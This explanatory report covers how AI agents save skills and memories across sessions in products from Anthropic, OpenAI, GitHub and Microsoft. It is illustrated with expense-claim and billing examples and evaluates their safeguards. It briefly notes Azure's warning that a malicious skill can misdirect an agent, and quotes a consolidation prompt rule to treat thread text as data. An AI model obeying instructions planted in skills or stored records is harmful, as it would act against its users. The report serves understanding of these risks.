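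The line between skills and retrieved documents is less clear. Li and colleagues compare the two and say that retrieval provides no procedural guidance. That seems too strict, since the portal's help page could easily list the steps for shrinking a scan. A skill differs mainly in its packaging. Its author writes it for an agent, says when it applies and may include a script. A help page written for employees has none of this, so the agent has to work out how to use it.

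### How the format spread

The format was not tied to Claude. On the day of the launch, Willison pointed out that a user could tell Codex or Google's Gemini CLI to read a skill's file and follow it, even though neither had built-in support for skills. OpenAI soon added that support. The AI Track's *Anthropic Launches Enterprise Agent Skills as an Open Standard to Challenge OpenAI* reports that in early December 2025 the developer Elias Judin found skill folders in ChatGPT and Codex with much the same structure and naming as Anthropic's.

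Anthropic published the Agent Skills format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. *Agent Skills* (Willison, 2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" but heavily under-specified. Both qualities probably helped the format spread, because a company could adopt it in a few days and settle the remaining details to suit its own product.

On 11 February 2026, OpenAI added skills to its Responses API, the interface developers use to build products on its models. OpenAI's *Skills* explains that a developer uploads a folder, and OpenAI stores each upload as a numbered version. A request can name a particular version or use the default, which the developer can change. Microsoft offers the same feature through its Azure cloud service. Its *Use skills with the Azure OpenAI Responses API* warns developers to treat every skill as privileged code, since a malicious one can misdirect the agent.

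In April, GitHub (2026) released a command that installs skills from its site for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and its own Copilot. By November, according to *SkillBuffBench*, every major agent harness supported skills.

The same skill folder can behave differently in different products. Claude Code accepts header fields outside the standard, and a skill that uses them fails to upload to Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai. Products also differ in the priority they give a skill's text. Anthropic puts skill descriptions in the system prompt, the part of the context window that the developer controls. With the Responses API, OpenAI puts them with the user's messages and gives a skill's instructions the same priority as anything else the user provides, so the model should follow the developer's instructions if a skill conflicts with them.

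Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 skills in public collections in January 2026 and 2,014,000 a few months later. On the busiest day, 7 April, people and programs added 33,692. About 88% of the 2,014,000 came from online marketplaces, and most of the rest came from GitHub and similar sources.

The count overstates how much distinct know-how is available. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so a skill that appears both on GitHub and in a marketplace counts twice. They scored skills for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and the average was 6.2 out of 12. The total also doesn't show how many of these skills anyone uses.

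### People who write skills

Vendors write skills for common jobs. Anthropic supplies ones for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and OpenAI has its own for spreadsheets and other work. Anthropic's *Skills overview* lists three other groups of authors: partner companies such as Notion, Figma and Atlassian, whose skills explain how to use their services; administrators, who install skills for a whole organisation; and individual users, who write their own.

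In most organisations, the people with the useful knowledge don't write software. In the expenses example, the knowledge belongs to someone in accounts who knows which claims get sent back and why. Anthropic reports that product managers, analysts and other specialists have begun to write skills, and says they can make and test a first one in under 30 minutes. Its examples range from a skill of about 100 lines for writing status reports to one of more than 2,500 lines for analysing genetic data.

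### Asking the model to write one

That half-hour estimate is for people using skill-creator, a skill that contains instructions for writing other skills. The model follows these instructions while it questions the user. OpenAI has a tool of the same name that prompts the user to specify what the skill should do, when the agent should use it and whether it needs scripts.

Anthropic's version can also test the resulting skill. In Claude Code, it helps the user write sample requests, then runs each one in a fresh context with and without the skill. It grades the outputs and reports the difference in success rate, time and tokens. It can also run a blind comparison of two versions of a skill, and check a skill's description against requests that should and shouldn't trigger the skill. The fresh context is important because the conversation in which someone wrote a skill contains explanations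 missing from the file, and a test in that conversation could succeed only because of them.

People often ask an agent to write a skill after it has done the work. Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude kept writing the same script to apply the company's style to slides, so they asked Claude to save it as a tool for itself. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) recommends doing this generally, by having Claude record the approaches that worked and the mistakes it made. Claude can then draw on a real attempt instead of having to predict what will be difficult. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents that prepared skills before attempting a task did worse than agents with no skills.

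### Showing the agent what to do

Some procedures are easier to demonstrate than to describe. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI released a feature that lets Codex watch a person carry out a task on a Mac and turn it into a skill, according to *Record and Replay* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI's *Record & Replay* suggests filing an expense as one use.

The user chooses to record a skill, explains the goal and approves the recording. Codex observes the user's actions and the contents of the windows until the user stops the recording. It then drafts a skill that covers when to use the procedure, what information it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. The user can ask for changes. In a later session, the user supplies whatever is different, such as a new receipt, and Codex carries out the task with the tools it has, without necessarily repeating the original clicks. The feature was not initially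 available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

A recording shows only what happened on one occasion. If the employee demonstrated an expense claim with six small receipts, Codex could not learn about the 5-megabyte limit from it. Codex might also mistake a one-off choice for a rule, such as always using the cost centre the employee selected that day. OpenAI advises users to say beforehand which details will vary, and to add decision points and hidden preferences to the draft afterwards. The result still depends on the user noticing what the recording left out.

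### Skills that Claude Code writes for itself

In all these cases a person asks for the skill. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it hoped eventually to let agents "create, edit, and evaluate Skills on their own". Claude Code now does some of this for one kind of work, building and running the software a developer is working on.

A developer can type /verify to have Claude check that a change works in the running program. If nobody has recorded how to build and start that program, Claude works it out, which may involve setting up a database or finding missing settings. It then saves the steps that worked as a SKILL.md file in the project. This is self-directed accumulation, because the developer asked only for a check. Claude follows the saved steps in later sessions, as do other agents working on the project. Claude edits the file only if following it made a run go wrong, for example because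 a command failed or a step was missing.

After one request for a check, the saved skill can also lead Claude to run routine checks unprompted in later sessions. If the skill is in the project's main folder when a session starts, Claude Code by default tells Claude to run it before each commit, when a developer saves a set of changes to the project's history. Changes to documentation or tests are exempt. Developers can read, edit or delete the file, or turn the instruction off.

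Like most coding work, this gives the agent a fairly clear signal of whether it succeeded. For other kinds of work, the user still has to start the process, according to Anthropic's documentation. To find out whether a skill for expense claims helps, the user has to supply realistic examples and ask skill-creator to test the skill.

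## What do assistants and coding agents write down by themselves?

Most of what assistants and coding agents save without being asked is loose notes rather than skills, though Claude Code saves a skill when it works out how to build and run a program. ChatGPT's notes are mainly about its user. Coding agents also record commands, the causes of errors and the fixes that worked, and OpenAI's Codex can turn some of these notes into skills.

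### ChatGPT's notes about its users

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) explains that users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. ChatGPT added each detail to a list of saved memories. It was poor at picking up details unprompted. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, says that ChatGPT relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The entries also went out of date, so in August the list would still describe the trip as a plan.

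In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations as well as its list of saved memories. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, began going through users' chat histories and writing memories from them on its own. Free users got a lighter version in June 2025 that covered only recent conversations. OpenAI kept the saved list alongside dreaming for another year because dreaming didn't work well enough alone.

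Dreaming V3, which OpenAI released in June 2026, can work without the list. It keeps a broad summary of what ChatGPT knows about the user and revises it over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Paying subscribers in the United States got it first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other countries and to free users over the following weeks. It had become practical to serve free users because the process now needed about a fifth of the computing power it had before.

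According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of their memories, but it may omit details that ChatGPT uses. Some users can switch back to the old list. In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated company workspaces, the new version is off until an administrator makes it available.

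OpenAI tested the new version on three abilities, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores for the 2025 and 2026 versions. Recall of facts, such as recommending equipment that fits a camera the user has mentioned, rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. Respect for preferences, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Accuracy over time, such as recommending restaurants near home to a user who has returned from Singapore, rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

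None of these tests measures whether ChatGPT gets better at a task by repeating it. OpenAI's examples of useful memories are mostly facts too, such as that the user owns a coffee shop or has a toddler who loves jellyfish. The two examples closest to a procedure are a preference for meeting notes with action items at the bottom and a monthly business review with three takeaways per chart. Both describe what the result should look like, and ChatGPT has to work out how to produce it. With the expense claims, ChatGPT might remember that the employee travels every month and likes claims grouped by trip, but OpenAI describes no memory as detailed as the steps for checking and compressing a receipt.

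Some people used saved memories to control how ChatGPT works. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes using them as "a lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change to a summary very disruptive. A list keeps a rule in the words the user approved, but software that keeps rewriting a summary may change them, and a rule such as "never round the totals" can lose its meaning if a single word changes. Zhang and colleagues built ACE to avoid a more extreme version of this problem, in which one rewrite shrank an agent's notes to almost nothing.

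Anthropic and Google added similar memory to their chat assistants in 2025. Google's Gemini began to draw on past chats in August, with the setting on by default. Claude's memory followed in September, at first for companies, with a separate memory for each project. Anthropic designed it for work, so it covers a team's projects and ways of working as well as personal preferences. This makes it a little closer to procedural memory than ChatGPT's, though it is also a summary rather than a set of steps.

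### Claude Code's notes on each project

Coding agents have more procedures to learn, since every software project has its own way of building, testing and releasing the program. In February 2026, Anthropic added auto memory to Claude Code, where it is on by default. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists build commands, debugging insights, notes on how the program fits together, and the developer's habits among the things Claude records as it works. Claude saves information when it decides it would be useful in a future conversation, so it doesn't save something in every session. The screen shows "Writing memory" when it does.

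The notes for each project go in a folder on the developer's computer. A file called MEMORY.md serves as an index, and Claude can add topic files such as debugging.md. At the start of every session, the harness loads the first 200 lines of MEMORY.md or the first 25 kilobytes, whichever is less. At about four characters per token, 25 kilobytes is roughly 6,000 tokens. Claude opens the topic files only when it needs them, much as it does with the reference files in a skill.

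Because of this limit, Claude always reads a warning on line 150 but reads one on line 250 only if it opens the rest of the file. Claude therefore tries to keep the index short by moving details into topic files. CLAUDE.md has no such limit, but Anthropic recommends keeping it under 200 lines because Claude follows long files less reliably.

Claude Code stores people's instructions separately from Claude's own notes, but some instructions end up in the notes. If a developer tells Claude to remember that certain tests need a local database, Claude saves this in its notes folder unless the developer asks for it to go in CLAUDE.md. The folder can then contain a developer's stated requirement next to a guess Claude made after one failed test. Claude treats both CLAUDE.md and its notes as context and may not follow either. For a step that must always happen, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command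 that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model decides.

Auto memory is also local. Copies of a project on the same computer share one folder, but the notes aren't available on the developer's other machines or to colleagues. To pass on a lesson, the developer has to put it in a file the team shares, such as the project's CLAUDE.md or a skill.

### How Codex turns old threads into memory

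Codex also keeps its notes in files on the developer's computer, but writes them after the work is over. *Memories*, OpenAI's user documentation, describes a background process that goes through old threads (OpenAI's name for sessions). As of May 2026, the feature was off by default and unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. It became available there in June, also off by default, according to a changelog entry quoted in *Now in Europe*, a post on OpenAI's forum.

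Suppose a developer working on a billing program has turned memories on. On Monday 9 March, the developer asks Codex to add a currency field to invoices. Codex changes the file that defines an invoice and runs the tests. Twelve fail with the message "unknown field: currency". Codex checks its spelling and rewrites one of the tests, but neither helps, so it undoes the rewrite. It then finds that the tests read a second file, which a command called "make schema" generates from the first. It runs the command, and all the tests pass. During the thread, the developer also pastes in the password for a test database.

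Codex waits until a thread has been idle for some time before adding anything from it to memory, so that it doesn't summarise work the developer is about to resume. The process then starts the next time the developer opens a session, according to OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), a guide for programmers included in Codex's open-source code. The thread on the currency field might therefore not be summarised until Tuesday afternoon, when the developer opens Codex for something else.

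In the first stage, a model reads each eligible thread separately. It skips threads that are too old. For each of the others, it writes a detailed note and a short summary, unless it finds nothing worth keeping. Vaughan reports in *Codex CLI Memory Internals* that this stage uses a small, fast model and handles up to eight threads at once. The software removes any secrets it finds in the results before storing them, so the database password should not be saved. OpenAI still advises developers to review the files before sharing them.

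The second stage combines notes from many threads. Mem0's *How memory works in Codex CLI* puts the default limit at 256 recent threads. Codex ranks their notes by how often later sessions have used them, then by date. If the selection is the same as last time, Codex stops. Otherwise, it starts a consolidation agent, which uses a second model to update the memory folder. Only one consolidation agent can run at a time. After a successful run, Codex waits several hours before it starts another, according to *Self-improvement*, a chapter of an online guide to agent harnesses.

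A Codex user published the instructions for one consolidation run in April 2026, under the title *Memory Writing Agent*. Of the run's 30 threads, 29 had also been in the previous run, and one, about an electronics project, was new. The instructions tell the agent to concentrate on additions and removals, and to change nothing if it finds nothing worth saving. It must treat text in the threads as data, not as instructions. It must not invent facts or claim to have checked something it did not check.

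The agent's main product is a file called MEMORY.md, which has the same name as Claude Code's index but works more like a handbook. The instructions ask the agent to keep exact error messages and commands, because a later agent will search for those words. They also ask for failures in the form of a symptom, a cause and a fix. A shortened entry for the billing program might look like this:

```
Task group: billing / schema changes
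Applies to: ~/work/billing only

Task 1: add a currency field to invoices (all tests pass)
  Source: rollout_summaries/2026-03-09-currency-field.md
  Keywords: unknown field, make schema, invoices

Failures and how to do differently
  "unknown field: currency" in the tests
  -> the tests read a generated file that was out of date
  -> run make schema, then run the tests again (Task 1)
```

The "Applies to" line keeps agents from applying the lesson to other projects, where "make schema" might do something else or not exist. The source line points to the first-stage summary, so a later agent can look up the evidence.

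The consolidation agent also updates a shorter file, memory_summary.md, which describes the user and lists the topics in the handbook. The harness loads this summary into the context window at the start of each session. Vaughan gives the limit as 5,000 tokens, close to the maximum Claude Code loads from its index.

The next week, the developer asks Codex to add a tax code to invoices. The summary mentions schema changes in the billing program, so Codex searches the handbook for "schema", finds the entry, and runs the command before the tests, which pass the first time. Codex then cites the entry in its answer, and the harness adds one to that memory's usage count.

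This count makes the memory more likely to stay in the selection but, unlike ACE's counters, doesn't show whether the memory helped. If Codex had wrongly concluded on 9 March that the tests needed a restart, it might cite that advice every week and so keep it near the top. The tests would probably expose this mistake quickly, but a bad lesson about how to write a report could last much longer.

Codex deletes lessons that go unused. When a thread drops out of the selection, the consolidation agent removes whatever only that thread supported. The default limit is thirty days without use, according to Mem0. This keeps old advice from piling up, but it suits frequent work better than rare work. If a developer changes the invoice format twice a year, Codex would have deleted the lesson about "make schema" each time, and a lesson used only for a monthly expense claim would be right at the limit.

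### When Codex writes a skill

Codex's consolidation agent can also write skills. OpenAI's user documentation doesn't mention this in its description of the memory files, but the guide in the open-source code lists a skills folder, along with the handbook and the summary, for the agent to update. The instructions reproduced in *Memory Writing Agent* explain when it should write skills. That copy appears to be genuine, because the chapter *Self-improvement* quotes the opening of the same instructions and gives their location in OpenAI's code.

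The agent should create a skill when a procedure has come up more than once and would clearly save time or prevent errors. Suitable subjects include a recurring sequence of commands, a common failure with a proven fix, and a format the agent must follow exactly. The procedure doesn't have to be useful outside one project. The agent should not write a skill if too much about the procedure is still unknown, and it should improve an existing skill rather than add one that overlaps.

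After the currency field task, the lesson about "make schema" would stay in the handbook, because it had come up only once. After the tax code task, the agent has seen the procedure twice and has evidence that it works. It could now write a skill called update-schema, with a SKILL.md file that lists the steps for later agents: edit the definition, run the command, run the tests and check that they pass. The instructions require every skill to cover when to use it, what to check beforehand, the steps, common problems and how to confirm success. That is more than the Agent Skills format requires, and the section on confirming success gives later agents something like a termination condition.

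The instructions recommend that the agent also include a script. A script should avoid destructive actions or ask for explicit confirmation before taking them. For a procedure with outside effects, such as releasing software or deleting files, the agent should add a setting that stops a model from choosing the skill on its own.

Codex's instructions require two successes, whereas Voyager saved a program after one. But two is still few, and the same model may misread both successes for the same reason. For instance, if the developer's tests never covered the new fields, they would pass both times whether or not the fields worked.

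The consolidation agent runs with no network access and can write only to local files, which limits the damage it can do directly. But it never asks the user for approval, so a new skill can affect the next session before anyone has read it.

It is less clear how often Codex writes skills in practice. The instructions call skills optional, though "highly recommended" when the agent first builds its memory. The evidence from the code dates from April 2026. In October, ClawBeat's *Agents memory* (2026) still described consolidation as a possible source of reusable skills, but it is a summary of a technical article and so is weak evidence of what the current code does.

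Codex's instructions also say that when memories compete for space, the agent should usually keep what it has learned about the user's preferences over procedures, unless a procedure records an unusually valuable shortcut or a fact that was hard to find. The stated aim is to reduce how often the user has to correct or interrupt the agent. OpenAI evidently expects a preference such as "don't edit files outside this folder" to save a developer more trouble than a record of how one bug was fixed.

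That seems reasonable for software, where an agent can often rediscover a command by reading the project's files but can't discover a preference nobody has written down. It is less obviously right for the expense portal. The employee may have no strong preferences about receipts, but every time the agent forgets the size limit, three uploads fail.

### Memories from the screen

Codex can also build memories from work that a person does without it. Chronicle, an optional preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on Macs, took screenshots that background agents turned into Codex memories. *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the preview to April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the software deleted the screenshots after six hours but kept the memories as text files, which Codex could use to work out what the user had been doing and with which tools.

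On 13 August 2026, OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps instead of taking pictures. It is off by default, according to 9to5Mac. The raw record stays on the computer for up to 48 hours, while a short Codex session turns it into memories (Vaughan, 2026, *Computer History and the Ambient Memory Pipeline*). These go in the same folder as Codex's other memories, so a developer who turns the feature on in the ChatGPT app also makes them available to Codex in the terminal, without a separate choice. The files are not encrypted (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*).

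Computer History also looks for repeated work. If the employee files expense claims by hand after three trips, it might detect the pattern and suggest a skill or a scheduled task. Codex writes the skill only if the employee asks. With Record & Replay, the user has to decide to record before starting the job, whereas Computer History can find a procedure in work already done. It also has several examples to compare, so it should be less likely to treat a one-off choice as a rule.

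Codex therefore has two ways to create skills from past activity. Computer History suggests a skill based on the user's own work and creates it only if the user asks, while the consolidation agent writes skills from Codex's work without asking. The rules may differ because a skill based on activity across someone's whole computer could reveal more than they expect, whereas a coding thread contains only what happened in that session.

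Computer History was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland when it launched. OpenAI has since opened it to Business customers there, but it is still off by default and an administrator must allow it first.

### Copilot's facts about a project

GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, keeps narrower notes than Codex and checks them before use. GitHub (2026) opened the feature, Copilot Memory, to all paid plans as a preview in January. Users had to turn it on at first, but in March GitHub turned it on by default for individual subscribers (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). It is also on by default in Microsoft's code editor (Microsoft, *Use memory with agents in VS Code*). For companies, it stays off until an administrator enables it. GitHub kept that default in June, when it extended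 the feature to company users' personal preferences (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*, 2026).

Copilot saves facts about a project, such as its coding conventions, its build commands and which files have to change together. It stores each fact with references to the lines of code that support it. When a fact seems relevant later, Copilot checks those references against the current code and uses the fact only if the code still supports it. In GitHub's example, Copilot finds during a code review that certain settings in two files must match. When another Copilot agent later changes one of the files, it uses this fact to update the other.

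The check also keeps Copilot from using lessons that apply only to abandoned work. Copilot may save a fact about code in a proposed change that the team then rejects. Because the current code doesn't support that fact, Copilot won't use it.

Copilot also deletes memories that go unused for 28 days. When the preview opened in January, GitHub said memories expired after 28 days. It later wrote in its documentation that the 28-day period may restart each time Copilot confirms and uses a memory, so a useful memory can last indefinitely.

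Copilot can check "the tests read a generated file" against the code by looking at the tests. Procedures are harder to check. Copilot can confirm that "make schema" still exists, but not that it should be run before the tests. For personal preferences there is usually no code to check, so Copilot has to judge whether they still apply. The expense portal's 5-megabyte limit would be harder still to check, because the agent can't read the software that sets it.

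The billing session would leave different traces in each product. These entries are invented, but follow what each company describes.

| Product | What it might keep | Who could use it later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The user works on a billing program and is adding support for other currencies. | The same user |
| Claude Code | Run make schema after changing a field, or the tests fail. | The same developer, on the same computer |
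| Codex | The error message, its cause and the fix, with a link to the thread. After a second case, possibly a skill. | The same developer, on the same computer |
| Copilot | Run make schema after changing a field, with a reference to the code that defines the command. | Anyone on the project who has Copilot Memory |

Copilot shares the facts it saves about a project with everyone who uses the feature on that project, but it saves them only in response to actions by people with write access to the code. In a team of ten who all use Codex, each developer's agent might have to discover "make schema" separately, unless someone adds it to the project's AGENTS.md. With Copilot, one discovery could be enough for the whole team, but a mistake would also reach everyone if the code it refers to appeared to support it.

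## How do agents learn from their past sessions between jobs?

Codex's consolidation agent tidies one developer's notes on one computer. A company that runs an agent for thousands of customers or employees has far more sessions to learn from. In 2026, Anthropic, Microsoft and Zep, a company that sells memory for agents, began offering tools that go through finished sessions and turn them into better notes or new skills. They differ in what counts as evidence for a lesson and in who decides whether the lesson takes effect.

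### Why notes decay

An agent writes most of its notes in the middle of a job, when it can see only the current session and someone is waiting for the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that saving a note has to be quick, because any delay holds up the task, but a good note takes compute-heavy model calls to extract the lesson, compare it with existing notes and settle any conflict. One solution is to save rough notes during the job and improve them while the agent is idle. In *Auto-Dreamer*, for example, the component that writes notes never searches the existing ones.

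Suppose a company lets all its employees use the expenses agent, and every session writes to one shared memory store. By the end of May, the store might contain these notes:

```
28 March  The portal rejects large scans. Compress hotel bills first.
14 April  Attachments over 5 MB fail. Shrink them to 3 MB.
 6 May    Uploads failed for ten minutes, then worked. If an upload
          fails, wait and retry.
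21 May    A 12 MB scan went through. The help page now gives a limit
          of 20 MB.
```

Each note was reasonable at the time, but together they are a poor guide. The first two overlap, the fourth makes the second outdated, and the third treats one outage as a general rule. An agent that reads them in June might shrink a scan unnecessarily or keep retrying a file that the portal will never accept. The agent that wrote the last note had no reason to correct the April one, because it was only recording what happened in its own session.

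Out-of-date instructions can be worse than none. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) compared how well agents reused skills before and after their environment changed, in four kinds of task. After the change, some skills that had helped lowered performance by more than 10 percentage points compared with having no skill, or raised the cost of the work by nearly 40%. In other cases the agent still succeeded as often, but the skill saved it less effort. Soatto's remedy is to save checks from successful runs and replay them later. If a result conflicts with the skill, the system repairs the affected part, or rebuilds the skill if that isn't enough.

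A review between sessions can compare notes that would not have come up together in any single session. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a cautious version of this review. One model call checks recent records and related older ones for conflicts, duplicates and fragments that belong together. A second call plans how to merge, update or archive them. When it is unclear whether two records concern the same thing, or which came first, the system is designed to favor linking them over archiving one.

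The review can also introduce errors. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without notes, gave it the correct solutions, and had it write lessons from them. When it wrote all the lessons in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated them after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles by the tenth round. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

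One cause they identified is that a rewrite can drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. "Compress scans over 5 MB" might become "compress scans", and a later rewrite based only on the shorter version can't restore the limit. This is a reason to review many sessions at once instead of rewriting notes after every job, and to keep the original traces so that later reviews don't have to rely on earlier summaries.

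### How Anthropic's dreaming works

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced dreaming in Claude Managed Agents, its service for hosting developers' agents. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that looks for patterns no single agent would see, including recurring mistakes, ways of working that several agents arrived at, and preferences a team shares.

One run of the process is called a dream. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for developers, explains the steps:

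1. The developer selects one memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions, and chooses a Claude model to do the work.
2. The service copies the memory store.
3. The model reads the notes and the transcripts together. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights.
4. The service delivers the result as a separate memory store. It never changes the original.

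A dream takes a few minutes to a few hours, depending mostly on how many transcripts it covers. If it fails or the developer cancels it, the partial result remains available and the original stays intact. The developer can watch the dream as it runs and read its transcript afterwards.

For the expenses agent, the new store might say:

```
The portal accepts attachments up to 20 MB (5 MB before May).
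Compress larger scans, then check that the date and total are legible.
If a file under the limit fails, retry after ten minutes. The portal had
a short outage on 6 May.
```

None of the four notes includes the legibility check, but the model could have found it in the March transcript. Reading transcripts as well as notes helps because transcripts also show what the agent did but didn't write down. Preferring the latest value, however, works only when the newest information is also the most reliable. This gives the right size limit here because the limit did change, but it could give a wrong answer if the agent had misread the help page in a recent session.

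Developers can add instructions, such as "focus on coding style preferences" or "leave certain content unchanged." These instructions guide the whole rewrite, so a request to change one particular sentence usually has no effect. The developer has to make that kind of change by editing the new store directly.

### Automatic updates or review

According to Anthropic, developers can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first. Either way, the agent uses the new notes only after the new store is attached to its sessions. To review the changes, a developer can read the store, then attach or delete it. To automate updates, a developer can write software that starts a dream on a schedule and attaches the resulting store when the dream finishes.

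The developer can also attach the new store alongside the old one, but this could bring back the contradictions that the dream removed. An agent with both versions of the expenses notes would again read two different limits, 5 MB and 20 MB.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes separating the proposal from the change as the main safeguard in systems like this, because it leaves a record that people can inspect. But when updates are automatic, nobody may read that record until something goes wrong. A reviewer who knows the expense portal could check the three entries above in a minute, but a rewritten store covering hundreds of procedures would take much longer, and a missing condition is easy to overlook.

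Running dreams automatically could also cause the problem that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found, because the notes are rewritten repeatedly if each night's dream starts from the previous night's result. Anthropic's design limits this risk because every dream also reads real transcripts, and the developer can return to an older store. Nobody has published a test of whether these safeguards are enough over, for example, a hundred successive dreams.

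As of November 2026, dreaming was still a research preview, though Anthropic had expanded it since launch. In its June documentation, Anthropic told developers to request access and offered three models. The November version lists ten models and no longer mentions a request. Anthropic charges the chosen model's normal price for the text it processes, so the cost grows roughly in line with the number and length of the sessions. It advises developers to start with a small batch and check whether the results are good enough.

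### Does a dream improve the agent's work?

A dream ends when the new store is ready, without testing whether an agent works better with it. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) criticises dreaming for this and presents a rival system, MemDream, which makes up questions that users might ask later and aims them at weak parts of the memory. The paper's claim that dreaming is mechanical is less convincing, because a language model does the rewriting and can follow a developer's instructions. Auto-Dreamer tests entries more directly by hiding some of the new ones during training to measure how much each contributes to later tasks. Duplicates get little credit, and harmful entries get negative credit.

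The best-known result for dreaming comes from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Its agents draft long documents, and dreaming helped them remember workarounds for particular file types and tools. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests.

A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so a sixfold rise means the agents originally completed at most about 17% of the tasks. They were probably failing often for the same few reasons, such as a file they couldn't open, and a short note about each could have fixed many failures. An agent that already completes 70% of its tasks has much less room to improve.

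Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, the original rate or what counted as completion. It also doesn't specify whether the agents in the comparison had ordinary memory without dreaming or no memory at all. If they had none, much of the gain could have come from keeping notes. Harvey's figure is therefore good evidence that stored workarounds can help a great deal in one setting, but it doesn't show how much the review between sessions added. Anthropic published separate memory experiments of its own in November 2026.

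### A refund that was five dollars too high

Microsoft's approach produces skills instead of rewritten notes. On 18 November 2026, the company described Skill Optimization, a feature of Foundry, its platform for building and running agents. *Learning agent skills from production traces*, by Komma, Kim and colleagues, explains the feature using a real mistake by a retailer's customer support agent.

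A customer asked to cancel a $33 order placed four hours earlier. The agent said cancellation was free and promised a full refund. But its system prompt set a $5 cancellation fee after two hours, so the refund should have been $28. The software recorded no error, and the response time was normal. Other traces from the same week contained the same mistake.

Skill Optimization starts with a sample of recent traces like these, any feedback on them and the agent's existing skills. It labels each trace as acceptable or in need of improvement. An analyst model then writes a lesson from the trace and must support it with quotations. For the cancelled order, the model might quote "placed 4 hours ago" and the agent's promise of a full refund. The system drops any quotation it can't find in the trace, and drops the lesson if none are left. This prevents the model from inventing evidence, although it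 could still draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine quotation.

The analyst model also compares each trace with others from the same batch that have the opposite label, looking at how each answer was put together. The traces it compares usually come from different requests, because customers rarely send the same question twice. Komma and colleagues find that this works best when an answer has the right content in the wrong form, for instance with a missing field or with steps in the wrong order.

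The refund mistake was different because the amount itself was wrong. A comparison could still help if another customer in the batch had cancelled after 90 minutes and correctly received a full refund. Together, the two traces would show that the fee depends on how long the customer waited.

Next, a planner reads all the lessons alongside the existing skills and looks for the smallest change that fixes the pattern. It can update several skills or create new ones. In Microsoft's example, the lesson became a section called "Cancel requests" in a skill. Such a section might read:

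```
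## Cancel requests

1. Find out how long ago the customer placed the order.
2. If it was more than two hours ago, subtract the $5 fee.
3. Tell the customer the fee and the refund before cancelling.
```

The agent's system prompt already covered almost everything in these steps, but the agent failed to apply the policy. A skill can still help because it gives the model the rule as a step to carry out when a customer asks to cancel. However, the company now has the same policy in two places. If the fee rises to $7 and someone updates only the system prompt, the instruction in the skill will still be to charge the old amount.

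### Testing the fix before anyone uses it

If the developer has set up a way to evaluate answers, Skill Optimization compares the agent with and without the proposed change on traces it did not learn from. Suppose the analyst had drawn too broad a lesson from the refund and written "subtract $5 from every cancelled order". The second order in this table is invented.

| | $33 order, cancelled after four hours | $60 order, cancelled after 90 minutes |
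|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | $28 | $60 |
| Agent with no new skill | $33 | $60 |
| Agent that always subtracts $5 | $28 | $55 |
| Agent that checks the time first | $28 | $60 |

Both versions of the skill correct the original mistake, so testing them on that order alone wouldn't reveal the difference. Testing on the second order shows that, with one version, the agent would cheat customers who cancel early. Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, a research project on improving skills, gives a more general reason for such tests. Skills tend to grow longer and drift as a model rewrites them, and a revision that looks sensible can make an agent worse without obvious signs.

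Many companies have no reliable way to evaluate their agents' answers. Foundry's earlier agent optimizer needed a set of test questions and an evaluator before it could improve an agent's instructions, and building these was often the hardest part. Skill Optimization can start without them and generates its own rubric for judging answers. Komma and colleagues report that the rubric correctly indicated whether a change helped or hurt in 31 of 35 runs. In the other four, a developer who relied on the rubric could have accepted a harmful change or rejected a useful one.

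Every proposed skill also goes through quality checks and a security scan that examines the file without running it. Foundry saves each accepted skill as a version that nobody can edit. It gives the reason for each change and identifies the traces behind each lesson, so a reviewer can check both. The agent does not receive the skill until a developer attaches it, and the developer can go back to the previous version if the new one works badly.

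In Microsoft's tests, agents scored an average of 9.2 points higher with the learned skills. The largest gain was 19.9 points on questions that were new to the agents, which is stronger evidence than a gain on the examples used for learning. But Microsoft created the benchmarks itself, modelling them on common business tasks. Customers' traces are likely to be messier, with less feedback and policies that change while the agent is in use.

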